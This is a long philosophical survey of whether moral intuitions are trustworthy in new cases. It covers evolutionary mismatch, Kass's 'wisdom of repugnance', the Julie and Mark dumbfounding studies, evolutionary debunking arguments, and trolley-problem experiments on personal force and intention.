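The comparison with water fleas may make people seem more mechanical than they are. Unlike a flea growing armour, a person who feels hostile to a stranger can reconsider. Cross-cultural research has also cast doubt on whether competition and disease have the effects that Buchanan and Powell describe. But their general point requires only that moral intuitions be somewhat plastic, and the change in attitudes to gay people is good evidence that they are.

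An evolved disposition might also have faded. Garvey (2018), in *The evolution of morality and its rollback*, argues that laws and courts now do much of what Stone Age moral instincts once did, such as catching cheats. Complex mechanisms evolve slowly but can be lost quickly, and an unused mental skill can weaken without any genetic change. Garvey compares this with experiments on memory, in which people who knew that a computer had stored a fact became worse at remembering the fact and better at remembering where to find it. He presents the decay of moral instincts as a possibility and doesn't claim to have shown it. If it did happen, it would help little in new situations, where the laws that people rely on may not exist yet.

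Other critics think that mismatch theories in ethics are shaped too much by the theorists' politics. Their main example is the economist Friedrich Hayek. In 1979 he described the demand for a just distribution of wealth as an "atavism", an instinct from small hunting bands that now threatened the market order. Someone who disliked markets could start from the same facts about those bands and conclude that the sense of fairness is healthy and the market is the harmful new environment. The facts about hunter-gatherers don't settle who is right. Human psychology is so varied that theorists can nearly always find a disposition to blame for something they already oppose. Cosmides and Tooby's choice of rent control as an example raises the same suspicion.

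The critics concede that a political motive doesn't make a theory false and that they have values of their own, but they also dispute the history behind mismatch theories. Many of these theories assume that morality evolved in small groups that were often at war, which would explain why people cooperate within their group and distrust outsiders. But archaeologists have found little evidence of widespread fighting between groups in the late Stone Age, and many of the warlike societies cited as examples are not hunter-gatherers. Some living hunter-gatherers belong to networks about ten times larger than the 150 people that Savulescu and Persson take as the usual limit. Scarcity may sometimes have encouraged peace, since a band that had run out of food could do better by visiting its neighbours than by fighting them. In modern experiments, people who cooperate more with their own group are not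 more hostile to others.

This evidence weakens any argument that depends on a warlike past, including the claim that people naturally revert to distrusting foreigners. But it does little to weaken Greene's argument, which requires only that people now face a problem that did not exist in the past, such as what they owe to a digital mind. None of this proves that the past was peaceful, and the evidence for the more hopeful account is also incomplete.

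### Where the feedback comes from

Learned intuitions still have to meet Hogarth's two conditions, representative experience and valid feedback. He calls a learning environment "kind" if it supplies both and "wicked" if feedback is missing, late or misleading. His best-known example is a physician in early twentieth-century New York who was famous for recognising typhoid before the symptoms appeared. The physician examined patients by feeling their tongues and spread the disease with his hands, so his predictions came true and he grew more confident in them.

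Some new moral problems arise in fairly kind environments. Crashes involving self-driving cars are public, and investigators can often find the cause within months. Public opinion on IVF became more favourable after people could see healthy children, which looks like the updating Railton describes. Much of the early worry in both cases was a prediction of harm that events could confirm or refute. With engineered human beings, some medical harms would show up in childhood, but effects on later generations would take decades to appear.

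Other problems give feedback too late or not at all. People who make climate policy today will be dead before its main effects arrive, and nobody will observe how a choice between two possible populations of trillions turns out. Near-total power distorts feedback, since few people tell a dictator he is wrong. Digital minds may be the most wicked case, because a chatbot built to be agreeable can thank its user warmly whether or not it feels anything. Someone who treats it as a friend therefore receives constant confirmation, much as the physician did.

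People may learn the wrong lesson even from quick and accurate feedback. In Greene's version of Railton's courtroom story, the prosecutor reads the jury even better than the defence lawyer does, and plays on its racial fears until it convicts an innocent man. His intuitions are very well trained for winning cases, but winning does not show that a verdict is just. Railton sees the same danger. People grow up in one family and one part of one society, so they learn from an unrepresentative sample, and children absorb their society's prejudices, even against groups they belong to.

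*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* concludes that philosophers still need to give reasons for trusting their moral intuitions, however sophisticated the learning process behind them. Railton's own account supports this, since he says that learning and empathy "are not magic" and can be only as good as the experience behind them. A good reason to trust an intuition would be a record of similar judgements that people were able to check. A society can build up such a record before making larger decisions if a new practice can begin on a small scale and be reversed, as IVF began with a few births, but not if the first step is irreversible.

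## The case for heeding aversion that cannot be explained

People can inherit practices developed by trial and error without knowing why they work. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich's best-known example is bitter cassava, a root that releases cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, separate the juice from the solids, boil the juice, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, but the remaining cyanide could damage the nerves over several years, too slowly for a woman to trace the illness to her cooking. If she dropped every step that nobody could explain, she would save hours of work but gradually poison her family.

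On the usual explanation, families that happened to prepare cassava more thoroughly stayed healthier, and others copied them without needing to know about cyanide. So when people can't say why they follow a custom, that is only weak evidence that there is no good reason for it. Feelings can help preserve such customs, because someone disgusted by the thought of breaking a rule will keep it even if nobody explains it.

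Other customs may have no hidden use. People in Madagascar inherit taboos from their ancestors against particular foods, words, trees and colours. Astuti and Bloch (2015) report in *The causal cognition of wrong doing* that adults there see nothing wrong with eating pork in itself. Those who avoid it do so out of respect for the ancestors who forbade it, whatever the ancestors' reasons were. Someone who inherits a set of customs can't easily tell which ones prevent poisoning.

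### Kass and Midgley on repugnance

Kass, an early opponent of IVF, wrote *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997) soon after scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep. He argued that people should heed their horror at human cloning even if they could not fully explain it. He admitted that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them, though he added that this is not always for the better. Revulsion can be fallible and still be evidence, so this admission does not by itself undo his whole position, contrary to an objection reported in Knowledge Problem's *Repugnance, Outrage, and Other Moral Excuses*.

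Kass thinks that in "crucial cases" repugnance expresses a wisdom that reason can't fully put into words. He asks whether anyone can give an argument adequate to the horror of eating human flesh, or of incest between father and daughter, even with consent. Someone who said that incest was wrong only because of the genetic risks of inbreeding would seem to miss the point. Kass concludes that widespread revulsion is "prima facie evidence" of a violation, evidence that stands until someone rebuts it. He puts the burden of argument entirely on those who want to dismiss the revulsion.

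Kass also tries to explain part of the horror. He argues that a cloned child would live in the shadow of the person it was copied from, family relationships would become confused, and parents would have the power over their child that a designer has over a product. He finds support in his opponents' insistence that nobody should be cloned without consent. They also insist that a clone would be a different person, so Kass asks what the original person would have to complain about. He suspects that they too sense a connection between genes and identity that their theory leaves out.

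The philosopher Mary Midgley argues more modestly in *Biotechnology and Monstrosity* (2000) that a feeling of "yuk" sometimes turns out to rest on legitimate objections, which people can in time spell out, weigh, and accept or reject. She treats revulsion as a reason to look for objections, whereas Kass thinks it can settle the argument even if none are found. Gonzalez-Arnal, in *Are chimeras 'natural'?*, denies that the feeling should count at all in judging the technology that produces chimeras, which combine material from different species. Midgley had linked the feeling to the unnaturalness of chimeras, and Gonzalez-Arnal replies that current evolutionary theory does not make them unnatural. But this reply challenges only one proposed reason for the revulsion, and Midgley's approach already allows that some reasons will be rejected.

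### Julie and Mark

Consensual incest is also the subject of the best-known experiment on moral judgements that people can't explain. In 2000 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues told about 30 American students a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday in France who decide to have sex. She is on the pill and he uses a condom. They enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it a secret, which makes them feel even closer. An interviewer asked whether this was OK and argued against the reasons students gave for condemning it, reminding them that no harm had come of it. Many ended up saying they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew it was. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding.

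Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) report in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* that 20% of the students in the original study at first said that what the siblings did was OK, and 32% said so by the end. The other 68% still condemned it, but some of them may have had reasons. *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement*, a doctoral thesis, points out that Haidt's team never reported how many students they classed as dumbfounded.

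Haidt concluded that a flash of revulsion produces the verdict and that people look for reasons afterwards. A sceptic could say that the students were clinging to an unfounded feeling, while someone who agrees with Kass could say that they knew something they couldn't put into words.

Royzman and colleagues suspected that the students didn't believe the story. They asked 24 other students to rate how believable parts of it were, from 0 (not at all) to 100. On average, the students gave 83 to the claim that the siblings would keep their secret, but only 25 to the claim that their relationship would not suffer. The researchers then ran their own version of Haidt's interview with 28 students. Of the 21 who condemned the siblings, 15 at some point chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet none of the 21 believed that the sex would have no bad consequences.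 When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most said they had felt pressured to drop their reasons or had thought they had to answer as if no harm were possible.

In a final study of 53 students, the researchers looked for people who believed the siblings had done no harm, thought breaking a norm was wrong only if it caused harm, and still condemned the siblings. They found four, and only one still met all three criteria after interviews about the inconsistency.

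Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, argue that people can accept that the story ended well and still have a reason to condemn Julie and Mark, because the couple took a risk. Most people would likewise condemn a drunk driver who got home safely. Using a milder story about first cousins, Stanley and colleagues found that participants who thought harm more likely also judged the act more harshly. Reading about three ways it could have gone wrong, such as failed contraception, raised the average rating of wrongness slightly, from 4.57 to 5.04 on a seven-point scale. In another of their experiments, disgust predicted condemnation of the cousins better than perceived risk did, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.61, so risk is probably only part of the explanation.

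Some dumbfounding also survives stricter tests. *Reasons or rationalizations* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues) argues that people who agree with a reason when a researcher offers it may not have based their judgement on it. The study therefore set aside only participants who had also stated the reason themselves, and it still found people who admitted to having no reason. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) put the sibling story to 42 students in China and 181 people from India. In China, 17% said the act was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason, as did 18% in India. These rates are close to the 16% and 20% that *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017) reported.

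Disgust can't be the whole explanation, because slightly more people in both countries were unable to explain their verdict on the footbridge dilemma. McHugh and colleagues suggest that people often learn to classify acts as wrong without discussing why, especially when the subject is taboo. In 2016 a committee of the Scottish Parliament rejected a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults in less than a minute, without discussing the arguments.

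On the whole, these studies support Midgley better than Kass. Many people who seem to have no reason for their aversion do have one, usually about harm, and can state it when given the chance. So it is a mistake to dismiss an aversion just because someone struggles to explain it, but the wisdom behind it can often be put into words. Some of the reasons may also come from the revulsion itself. Royzman and colleagues grant that people who already think an act is wrong may infer that it must do harm.

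Fieldwork in Madagascar offers an example closer to what Kass had in mind. Villagers told Astuti and Bloch that incest makes crops fail and canoes overturn, even if the couple don't know they are related, but couldn't give a satisfactory explanation. Astuti and Bloch suggest that incest threatens the whole system of kinship, which gives people their roles and duties, so imagining it permitted means imagining a life without rules. They did not test this interpretation against others. If it is right, the villagers have good reason to fear losing something they would find very hard to describe.

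### Telling informative revulsion from prejudice

People have also felt sure that harmless things were wrong. In Gallup polls, 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, compared with 94% in 2021. Stanley and colleagues mention that researchers have found dumbfounding about homosexuality too. Someone who was certain that a gay couple were doing wrong, but couldn't say why, was in the same position as Haidt's students.

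The philosopher Martha Nussbaum bases her objection to disgust on this kind of history. She argues that disgust expresses a fear of contamination by things such as faeces and corpses, which remind people that they are animals and will die. Societies then project the same qualities onto groups of people, and have treated Jews, women, gay men and low-caste Indians as dirty. She considers indignation more trustworthy because it involves a claim about harm that others can examine. She concludes that disgust is never a good enough reason to make something a crime, though harm can be.

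The best answer is that people may feel disgust before anyone has identified the harm. A smoke alarm is useful even though nobody needs it once they have seen the fire. How useful it is depends on how often it goes off for no reason, and the same is true of revulsion:

odds of wrongness after = odds before × P(revulsion if wrong) / P(revulsion if harmless)

Suppose, using invented figures, that most people feel revulsion at 90% of new practices that are wrong and at 60% of those that are harmless. Widespread revulsion then raises the odds that a practice is wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a 20% chance becomes about 27%. That is some evidence, but not enough to put the whole burden of argument on those who defend the practice. Kass's examples don't let us estimate the real figures, because he lists incest, cannibalism and murder, where nearly everyone agrees with the revulsion, and mentions false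 alarms only in passing.

Defenders of repugnance can strengthen their case by discounting the kinds that have gone wrong before. Disgust at a group of people has a much worse record than horror at what one person does to another. Defenders can also check whether the aversion fades when people get to know those involved. In Railton's example, familiarity with gay people weakened prejudice against them, whereas getting to know victims of incest is unlikely to make anyone more tolerant of incest.

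Kass would reply that people can also get used to evil, and he quotes Dostoevsky's murderer Raskolnikov saying so. So it matters whether an aversion fades because people learn that the harm they feared doesn't happen or because they merely stop noticing the harm.

### Old wisdom and new practices

Nobody can get to know the people affected by a practice that doesn't exist yet, and neither natural selection nor custom has tested it. When the Portuguese took cassava to Africa, they did not take the Amazonian method of preparing it, and no instinct protected people in its place. Centuries later, cyanide poisoning from badly prepared cassava is still a health problem in parts of Africa.

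Kass answers this by arguing that cloning, though new, threatens things that are old. In his view, people recoil because they sense a violation of things they rightly hold dear, including the ties between parents and children, and not because cloning is strange. A girl cloned from her mother would also be her mother's twin, and might seek a father's attention from her grandfather. If people's feelings about kinship reflect a general understanding of what families need, those feelings could be right even about a kind of family that has never existed.

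But then revulsion at cloning has to be a response to what cloning would really do to families, and some of it seems to be a response to a mistaken picture of cloning. Kass reports that people recoil from the idea of mass-produced lookalikes, but he also explains that cloning is not photocopying and that a clone of the actor Mel Gibson would start life as a baby like any other.

It is also hard to tell whether people fear for the family or just dislike what is unfamiliar. A friend asked Kass whether, if humans had always reproduced asexually and someone had just invented sex, he would have to defend asexual reproduction because it was natural. The question tests for status quo bias, a preference for things as they are. Kass replied that human life could never have existed without sex, because only the lowest forms of life reproduce asexually. Some lizards do too, but his reply also avoids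 the difficulty that people who had always reproduced asexually might well find sex revolting and feel just as sure that their revulsion was wise.

In 1997 people could also object to human cloning on grounds of safety, without relying on stored wisdom. Dolly's makers transferred 277 nuclei into eggs and implanted 29 embryos to get one live lamb, and Kass himself says attempting this with humans would be an unethical experiment on the child. Someone who felt horror at cloning and looked for a reason, as Midgley recommends, would have found this one quickly. Safer techniques could one day answer the safety objection, but it is hard to say what evidence could answer a revulsion with no stated reason.

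## What would make an intuition about a new case wrong

Kass thinks horror at human cloning is a sound response, and his critics think it is a mistake, but the two sides may not mean the same thing by "mistake". An intuition can be wrong only by some standard of correctness. Four are common in this debate: reproductive fitness, the social function of morality, moral truth, and the person's own considered judgement.

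Suppose a nurse reads about a sick child in a country she will never visit and feels she ought to pay for the treatment. The gift would be anonymous, and nobody she knows would hear of it.

Her intuition is a mistake by the standard of fitness, because the money could go to her own relatives and the child will never repay her. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that selection would not favour caring about strangers for their own sake, though it might favour being kind to possible trading partners (as set out in Cosker-Rowland, 2019, *Local Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*).

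It is less clear whether the nurse's intuition is wrong if we judge it by the social function of morality. Sinclair reports in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology* that the philosopher Richard Joyce thinks the capacity for moral judgement evolved because it encouraged people to help one another and sustained cooperation. A secret gift to a foreigner does nothing for cooperation in the nurse's town, and it may do slight harm if a local clinic goes short. If the relevant society is the whole world, her intuition may serve that function well. We can't tell from the history of morality which society counts, because the groups in which morality evolved were never that large.

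If some moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks, her intuition is right or wrong regardless of its effects on her descendants or her town. De Lazari-Radek and Singer believe one person's good matters no more than another's, so they would say she is right. An egoist, who thinks people have reason to pursue only their own interests, would say she is wrong.

The answer by the standard of considered judgement depends on what the nurse would think if she knew the facts and her views were consistent. If she believes that suffering matters wherever it happens, her intuition is probably correct. Her brother might think just as carefully, conclude that people should look after their own, and be correct by his own standard.

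Arguments about evolved morality often change standards halfway through, moving from fitness to one of the others without saying why.

### Belief pills

Debunking arguments try to show that the process behind a belief does not track the truth. In Joyce's best-known example, a man believes that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, then discovers that someone once slipped him a pill that causes this belief. A different pill would have made him equally sure that Napoleon won. His belief happens to be true, but he no longer has grounds for it and should look it up.

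Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the general form:

1. Some process explains why a person believes a claim.
2. That process does not track the truth about such claims.
3. So the person's belief is unjustified.

The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified, which is weaker than saying it is false. The first premise is also harder to establish than it looks. Kahane mentions a theory that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease that causes self-loathing. Even if they did, Marx could later have found good reasons for the ideas and come to hold them for those reasons. Moral beliefs are more vulnerable to this argument than most beliefs because people soon run out of reasons for them. Someone who thinks that pain is bad in itself usually has no further reason to give.

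Natural selection did not implant beliefs as specific as the one about Waterloo, so Joyce also imagines a pill that makes people form beliefs about Napoleon in general, while chance events determine which ones. He thinks those beliefs would be just as doubtful, and that moral beliefs are in a similar position. Our ancestors benefited from noticing boulders because the boulders were there, but on Joyce's account they benefited from moral judgements because these changed how they behaved, whether or not the judgements were true.

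Sinclair replies that a belief can be justified even if its truth plays no part in explaining it. People are justified in expecting the sun to rise tomorrow, although tomorrow's sunrise can't have caused that expectation. Similarly, someone might judge that an act of torture is wrong because it causes agony. If agony is what makes torture wrong, they are responding to the right thing, even if evolution explains why humans respond to agony. Sinclair admits that this assumes a moral claim, but he thinks the debunker has to show that the judgement is unreliable.

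That is a fair answer to someone who says no moral judgement is justified, but it is less reassuring about new cases. People detect agony through signs such as screams and pleas, and the students who spared the robot Nao heard it plead even though it felt no fear.

### Street's dilemma for realists

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) makes a similar argument against realism, the view that some truths about value hold independently of everyone's evaluative attitudes. She starts by claiming that natural selection has had an enormous, though indirect, influence on what people value. If humans had evolved to be more like lions, men might feel that killing another man's children was sometimes called for, and the mothers might not hold it against them.

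Realists then have to say how selection is related to the truths they believe in, and Street thinks both possible answers are bad:

- **There is no relation.** In that case selection has pushed human values around as wind and tides push a boat that is meant to be going to Bermuda. The boat could arrive by luck, but most value judgements are probably false.
- **Selection favoured ancestors who could grasp the truth.** This is a scientific hypothesis, and a simpler one does better. People who valued their children's lives left more descendants because they looked after their children, whether or not the children's lives had value independently of anyone's attitudes.

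A realist might say that reflection can correct evolution's influence on our value judgements. Street answers that we can test a value judgement only against other value judgements, which selection has also influenced. Kahane doubts that this influence extends to all of them, because values differ so much between cultures that evolution is unlikely to explain them all in any straightforward way. People could lower their confidence most in the judgements where evolution's influence seems strongest.

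Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can accept the first answer if a certain normative claim is true and the second if it is false, so the dilemma gives them no new worries. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* casts doubt on the evolutionary hypotheses that Street and Joyce rely on. But this may not help realists much because, as Kahane points out, a moral disposition produced by random genetic drift would be even more like the result of a coin toss.

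Pain is the hardest case for Street, since it seems bad whatever anyone thinks of it. She points to patients who say, after taking certain drugs, that they feel the same sensation but no longer mind it. She concludes that whether pain is bad depends on the sufferer's attitude to it. A realist could accept this and still say that it is bad for a creature to have a sensation it can't stand, whatever anyone else thinks.

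### Why only a local argument can single out new cases

Joyce's and Street's arguments are global: they apply to all moral beliefs, or to all beliefs about value. If such an argument succeeds, the belief that parents should feed their children loses as much support as any belief about digital minds. A global argument therefore can't justify trusting intuition in ordinary life while distrusting it in new situations.

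A local argument targets only some beliefs. Cosker-Rowland explains that anyone making one must claim both that an unreliable process produced those beliefs and that other beliefs escape the same criticism. Singer targets the horror of pushing a man off a footbridge, attributing it to an evolved response to hands-on violence, as Greene once did. He thinks the belief that five deaths are worse than one has no such explanation, since natural selection would not favor concern for strangers.

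Kahane thinks the second claim fails. If selection made people care about their relatives, and reasoning merely extended that care to strangers, the extension is as suspect as the original. He imagines a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. A critic tells him that his backyard is nothing special and that he ought to count all the grass in the world, which is no improvement if counting grass is pointless.

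Cosker-Rowland accepts for the sake of argument that Singer's version fails but denies that every local argument must fail. On Cosker-Rowland's principle, a belief loses its support when there is good reason to think that its cause would have produced it even if it were false. The mere possibility of such a cause isn't enough. A jury that convicts on fingerprints, DNA and eyewitnesses would also have convicted an innocent person framed by a perfect conspiracy, but that possibility doesn't undermine the verdict.

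New cases can supply the good reason. In *Moral Cheesecake, Evolved Psychology, and the Debunking Impulse*, Kelly describes a view of the mind as a set of specialised mechanisms, each of which may work well on the problems it evolved for and fail abruptly on others. Railton would object that moral feelings are more flexible than this. But the argument about Nao doesn't depend on a general theory of the mind. A plea can produce pity whether or not anything is afraid. Because people who plead usually are afraid, the argument counts against pity for Nao but not against pity for people.

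The argument works because nearly everyone agrees that pity is supposed to respond to suffering. A similar argument about cloning would be harder to make, because people disagree about what horror at cloning is supposed to detect.

### When there may be no answer

Street gives up realism but keeps morality. She sketches a form of constructivism on which a person has a reason to do something if they would judge so in reflective equilibrium, the state they would reach by adjusting their judgements until these fit together. The evolutionary origin of the person's values is then no longer a threat, because the judgements they would reach by scrutinising the values evolution helped supply determine what is true for them.

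On this view, an intuition can also be neither right nor wrong. If nothing in a person's values favours either answer to a question about populations of trillions, however long she reflects, then the question has no correct answer for her, and her intuition about it can't be mistaken.

A will can go wrong in similar ways. Suppose a man leaves his boat to his eldest daughter. If the executor gives it to a younger daughter, that is an error. If another clause leaves the same boat to his brother, the will is inconsistent. If he had only sons, and no other clause covers the boat, the answer is missing. Someone will still have to decide who gets it, but they can't find out by reading the will more carefully.

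In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2018) suggests how a moral question could have no right answer, starting with happiness. Scandinavian countries come top when researchers ask people to rate their lives, Latin American countries when they ask about positive emotions, and African countries when they ask about meaning. All three measures would rank a millionaire with a loving family above a prisoner in chronic pain, and children learn the word "happy" from clear cases like these. Two people can therefore agree for years about who is happy and then disagree about whether Finland is happier than Costa Rica, even though both understand the word.

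Alexander thinks moral ideas are similar. Utilitarians, religious believers and defenders of strict rules agree that giving to charity is good and robbing the poor is bad, but their theories diverge when taken to extremes. In his caricatures, utilitarianism would fill the universe with rats on heroin, and religious morality would have everyone singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. He compares the theories to San Francisco Bay Area train lines that share a route from Balboa Park to West Oakland, then split and end far apart, in Richmond and Warm Springs. A passenger who stays on the shared stretch never has to choose a line. Alexander suspects that his own morality amounts to following all the lines at once, so every destination seems awful once they split. Some readers have likened this to distribution shift in machine learning.

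One reader objected that someone with no real moral system should feel indifferent to painless extinction or a universe full of meaningless lives, not disgusted. Another replied that the disgust might be a first reaction that the person would not endorse on reflection. A middle possibility is that a reader who firmly judged both outcomes to be evil had values that ruled them out, even if those values didn't determine which of the remaining futures was best.

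Alexander says the problem arises only for people who, like him, think morality depends on our conception of it, since a realist can say that one line is correct. But a realist who learned morality from ordinary cases still has to find out which line is correct, and all the lines fit those cases.

### Erring by one's own lights

Even if people's values depend on their attitudes, their judgments about new cases can still be wrong by their own standards. In Street's example, a man thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment. If he would give up this belief after examining it alongside his other values, it is mistaken now, however sure he feels.

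Intuitions about new cases are often wrong because people don't know the relevant facts. A student who cares about real fear, and spares Nao because she thinks it is afraid, would change her mind if she learned that its plea was scripted. Facts about evolution can matter in the same way. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) imagine someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong, but who would drop the belief on reflection if they knew how it had evolved. For that person, evidence about how the belief evolved is evidence against it, even if constructivism is true. This example suggests that evolutionary debunking can work without truths independent of our attitudes when a person's own values make the origin of a belief relevant, although Kahane argues that it presupposes such truths.

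The way a case is presented can also mislead people. Picturing themselves inside the self-driving car seems to have swayed many of Railton's students. Few people think the right answer depends on where they imagine themselves sitting, so by their own standards they should distrust an answer that does.

Inconsistency is easier to detect but harder to correct. Someone who condemns a neighbour for ignoring a drowning child, but sees nothing wrong with ignoring a dying child abroad, must either find a relevant difference or give up one of the two judgements, and consistency alone doesn't determine which one to give up.

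A person could correct all these mistakes and still find that her values don't settle the question. Nobody has come close to correcting them all for digital minds or populations of trillions, so it is too early to say that human values can't settle questions about them.

Dale and Saad also argue that designers of an AI system can't avoid debunking arguments by having it follow human preferences, because people may want it to take such arguments into account. A local debunking argument might also undermine the belief that humans matter more than AIs without replacing it. Dale and Saad would rather an AI change its values too little than too much in response to these arguments, because people could correct too little change later, whereas a wrong change could make a safe system dangerous. They suggest giving power to a parliament of AIs with very different outlooks, which could act only when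 most or all of them agreed. The proposal is untested, and they concede that it suits only situations where waiting is safe, which excludes combat and motorway driving.

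## Trolley cases: what drives the judgements

A runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen. In the switch case, a bystander can send it down a side track, where it will kill one man instead. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. The philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson devised these dilemmas, and psychologists have since put them to tens of thousands of people. Most would divert the trolley but not push the man. In *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, a study of people who take part in research online, 74% said yes to the switch and 26% to the push. The gap was at least as wide among participants with little experience of such research (83% and 22%), so it doesn't come from having seen the puzzle too often.

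In both the switch and footbridge cases, one man dies and five live, so something else about the footbridge case must put people off. It could be something that matters morally, such as using a man's body as a tool, or a cue that has usually accompanied harm in ordinary life, such as the feel of shoving someone. An intuition that follows such a cue will go wrong when the cue or the harm occurs without the other, so which explanation is right also matters for other new moral problems.

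Even a strange trolley case may be made up entirely of familiar parts. Butterfill points out in *Which Moral Scenarios Are Unfamiliar?* that most people know what it is to be betrayed or used, or to have no good option.

### Hands, poles and trapdoors

Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, took the footbridge case apart. They recruited people in public places in New York and Boston and gave each of them one version, in which a man called Joe can save five workmen by sending a sixth, who wears a heavy backpack, onto the tracks. Participants rated how acceptable this was on a nine-point scale. The average ratings were:

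- 3.9 if Joe pushes the workman with his hands;
- 4.2 if he pushes him with a pole;
- 5.1 if he stands beside him and opens a trapdoor with a switch;
- 5.0 if he opens the trapdoor from a distance.

Participants' judgements depended on whether Joe's own muscles supplied the force that hit the victim, which the researchers call personal force. Touching the victim or standing near him made no significant difference. Shooting someone involves no personal force by this definition, because an explosion drives the bullet. A story about an overloaded speedboat gave the same pattern. Participants judged it about equally bad to push a passenger overboard by hand or with an oar, and less bad to accelerate so that he fell off the back.

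Some participants may have doubted that a man with a backpack could stop a trolley. The researchers asked them afterwards what they thought would really happen, and those who expected the plan to turn out worse also rated it lower. The effect of personal force remained after the researchers controlled for these expectations.

In all four versions Joe needs the workman's body to stop the trolley, but a further experiment varied this too. In one case Joe runs across a narrow footbridge to reach a switch and knocks a man off to his death on the way. Joe uses personal force here, but the death is only a side effect, and participants rated the case 6.3. When Joe had to push the man out of the way on purpose, the rating fell to 5.0. Two cases in which Joe only used a switch were rated about 5.9, whether or not he needed the victim's body. Personal force seemed to bother people only when the harm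 was part of the plan.

Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, repeated these experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries, which they grouped into Western, Southern and Eastern clusters. Personal force lowered ratings in all three clusters, by 0.6 to 1.1 points in the trolley story. The interaction with intention was clear only in the Western cluster. In the Southern cluster, it appeared in the trolley story when the researchers included participants who already knew such dilemmas, but it did not appear in the speedboat story. The main analyses were inconclusive for the Eastern cluster.

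That isn't good evidence that people in Eastern countries judge differently. The researchers excluded about 81% of participants from the main analysis, mostly because they already knew trolley dilemmas. Testing for the interaction required 1,800 people in each cluster, but the Eastern cluster had only 323. When the researchers included everyone, the interaction appeared in the Eastern cluster too, though only in the trolley story.

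Nearly all these participants were young, educated and online. *Small-scale utilitarianism*, a study of a horticultural population in Nicaragua, reports high acceptance of sacrificing one person to save more. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected 70,000 responses to three dilemmas and found the same general pattern in every country, though its strength varied widely. Whatever causes the pattern is therefore widespread, but upbringing or circumstances must change its strength.

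### A learned dislike of the act

*Solving the Trolley Problem* (Greene, 2016) favours model-free learning as the most promising explanation of these judgements. This is the kind of learning that leads a rat trained to press a lever for food to keep pressing when it is full. If people have learned an aversion to the act itself, they should feel averse to making a violent movement even when they know it will harm nobody.

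In *Simulating murder* (2012), Cushman, Gray and colleagues asked volunteers to perform acts that looked violent but were plainly harmless, such as firing a fake gun at the experimenter or smacking a toy baby against a table. Performing these acts constricted the volunteers' blood vessels, a sign of stress, more than watching someone else perform them or making similar movements that didn't imitate violence.

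The experiment shows that people can feel the aversion even when they don't believe harm will follow. Whether the aversion produces moral verdicts remains open, since the volunteers hit the doll despite feeling it, and presumably none of them thought that was wrong.

Personal force also doesn't easily explain why people react badly to firing a fake gun, since pulling a trigger, as Greene admits, is more like flipping a switch than like pushing. Learned aversion explains the reaction better, because people learn from films and news reports what guns do. Personal force may then be just one of many cues that feel bad because people have learned to associate them with injury.

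### Rules about using people

The legal scholar John Mikhail instead thinks that people follow moral rules they can't state, as speakers do with rules of grammar. These rules resemble those of criminal law and concern what the agent intended, what he merely foresaw, and whether the victim consented to being touched. The philosopher Frances Kamm treats intuitions about such cases as evidence of a real moral limit on harming people who threaten nobody, and tries to work out exactly what that limit is.

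On this view, people object to the push because Joe uses the man. The bystander at the switch doesn't use anyone, since her plan would work just as well if the side track were empty.

The two accounts make different predictions when the movement stays the same and only the victim's role changes, as in Thomson's loop case. The side track curves back to the main line just before the five, so the trolley will still kill them unless it hits the man on the loop and stops. If a heavy weight stands behind him, the weight will stop the trolley, so his body isn't needed. Mikhail and others found that people were more willing to turn the trolley when the weight was there. Greene and colleagues found no difference. They attribute the earlier finding to the wording of those studies, which called the victim a "heavy object" in one version but not in the other.

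*To beckon or not to beckon* (McHugh, Francis and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence. It starts from two cases invented by Railton. In one, you can beckon to a large man who can't see the trolley, and he will step in front of it and stop it with his body. In the other, you can wave five workers off the track, but another man will see you, step onto the track and die. Of Railton's ethics students, 87% would wave and 42% would beckon. Railton suggested that beckoning someone to his death is a betrayal of trust.

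McHugh and colleagues noticed that the two cases also differ in the role of the man's death, which is a means in one and a side effect in the other. They wrote two more versions, so that each gesture appeared with each role, and gave all four to 305 students in Limerick. The gesture made no difference to the ratings. On a scale from 1 (wrong) to 7 (right), students rated the act 5.0 on average when the death was a side effect and 3.2 when it was a means.

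A learned dislike of the act does not easily explain this, because hardly anyone has learned to dread waving. But the students saw every version, which may have prompted them to compare the cases and apply a principle. McHugh and colleagues then ran a larger study in which 2,213 people each read one version of four different stories. The table shows its results alongside Greene and colleagues' reanalysis of 19 dilemmas from older research. The percentages are estimates from a statistical model.

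| How the victim dies | Average rating, from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory), 2009 | Share who would act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect, no personal force | 4.25 | 79% |
| Side effect, personal force | 4.53 | 67% |
| Means, no personal force | 3.58 | 55% |
| Means, personal force | 2.92 | 47% |

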